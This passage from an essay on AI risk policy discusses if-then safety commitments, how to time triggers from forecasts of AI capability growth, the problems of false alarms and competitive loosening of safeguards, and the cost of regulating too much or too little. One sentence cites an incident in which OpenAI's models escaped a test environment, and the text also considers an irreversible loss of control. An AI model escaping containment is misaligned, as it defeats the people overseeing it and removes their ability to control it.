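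The ranking also comes from a small American panel in early 2025. The voluntary agreement that President Trump reached with AI companies in September 2026 fits the panel's expectations well. But the panel answered before the hacking incidents and resignations that made compulsory rules a serious subject in Congress, and a new panel might judge the feasibility of such rules differently.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

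Officials who disagree about the risk today may still agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. Researchers call such an agreement an *if-then commitment*. For example, officials might agree on tighter security or a halt to a model's release if the model can guide a novice through making a virus.

Companies already make such commitments. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published thresholds at which they would pause deployment or protect their models better. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want clear, verifiable limits on risks that everyone should regard as unacceptable.

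Triggers can save money as well as reduce argument. If risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely, paying for the earlier $20 billion measure now has an expected net benefit of $17 billion. If a warning sign would appear when the risk is 10%, and only then, waiting for it before paying would raise the expected net benefit to about $27 billion. But the warning could come too late for the measure to work. Even if the government spent nothing in that case, waiting would be better only if the warning had at least a 64% chance of coming in time.

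Forecasters can help by estimating the time between the trigger and the danger. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person 80 hours, and a safeguard takes a year to build. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so the government should start building when AI can do 10-hour tasks. If the length doubles every two months, the government should start at 75-minute tasks. A trigger that seemed cautious when officials wrote it can therefore become too late if AI progress speeds up.

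Forecasters have already misjudged the timing of one possible trigger, since AI matched the virologists more than five years before the median biosecurity forecaster expected. A government that had planned to prepare in the late 2020s would have had no safeguards ready. Forecasters should therefore give officials both a median date and an earlier one, such as the date by which they see a 10% chance that the threshold will have been crossed.

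A trigger that is too sensitive causes other problems. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up. Uncertainty about the threshold can also discourage cooperation. In experimental games about climate change, players had to contribute money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate.

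Competition can also weaken a commitment. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without those safeguards. That protects Anthropic from losing ground to a careless rival, but one company's failure could then loosen the rules for others. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their plans in advance, possibly with a bond they would lose if they didn't act.

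An incident can also serve as a trigger, and is harder to dismiss than a test score. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment might have qualified if someone had specified beforehand that such an escape counts. But an incident trigger only works for dangers that usually cause smaller accidents first. If the first serious loss of control is irreversible, nobody will be able to carry out the planned response.

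### The cost of being wrong

Needless restrictions can kill people. *Radical Optionality* describes a comparison between AI and nuclear power. Excessive regulation of nuclear power arguably deprived people of cheap, clean energy and probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. People who want to regulate AI as strictly should weigh those harms as well as the accidents the nuclear rules prevented.

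The same could happen with medicine. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in six million more deaths. Among eight billion people, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points saves the same number of lives on average. A delay that removed a tenth of the risk would therefore save as many lives as it lost if the risk were 0.75%, which is between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. This comparison is rough because it ignores future generations and counts a few extra years for an elderly patient as equal to a child's whole life. In earlier work, Jones likewise found that fairly large existential risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

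The opposite mistake, going ahead when the danger is real, is harder to correct because nobody can reverse an extinction. A government can lift an unnecessary pause, though it can't bring back those who died waiting for a cure. Jones cites a 2024 paper in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible. Delay gives people time to learn about the danger, so the argument for it is strongest when they are doing so.

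Restrictions can also outlast their reasons, because agencies and protected companies come to depend on them. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving a costly measure an expiry date and stating what evidence would justify renewing it. The date would have to be far enough away that AI companies couldn't just wait for the law to lapse.
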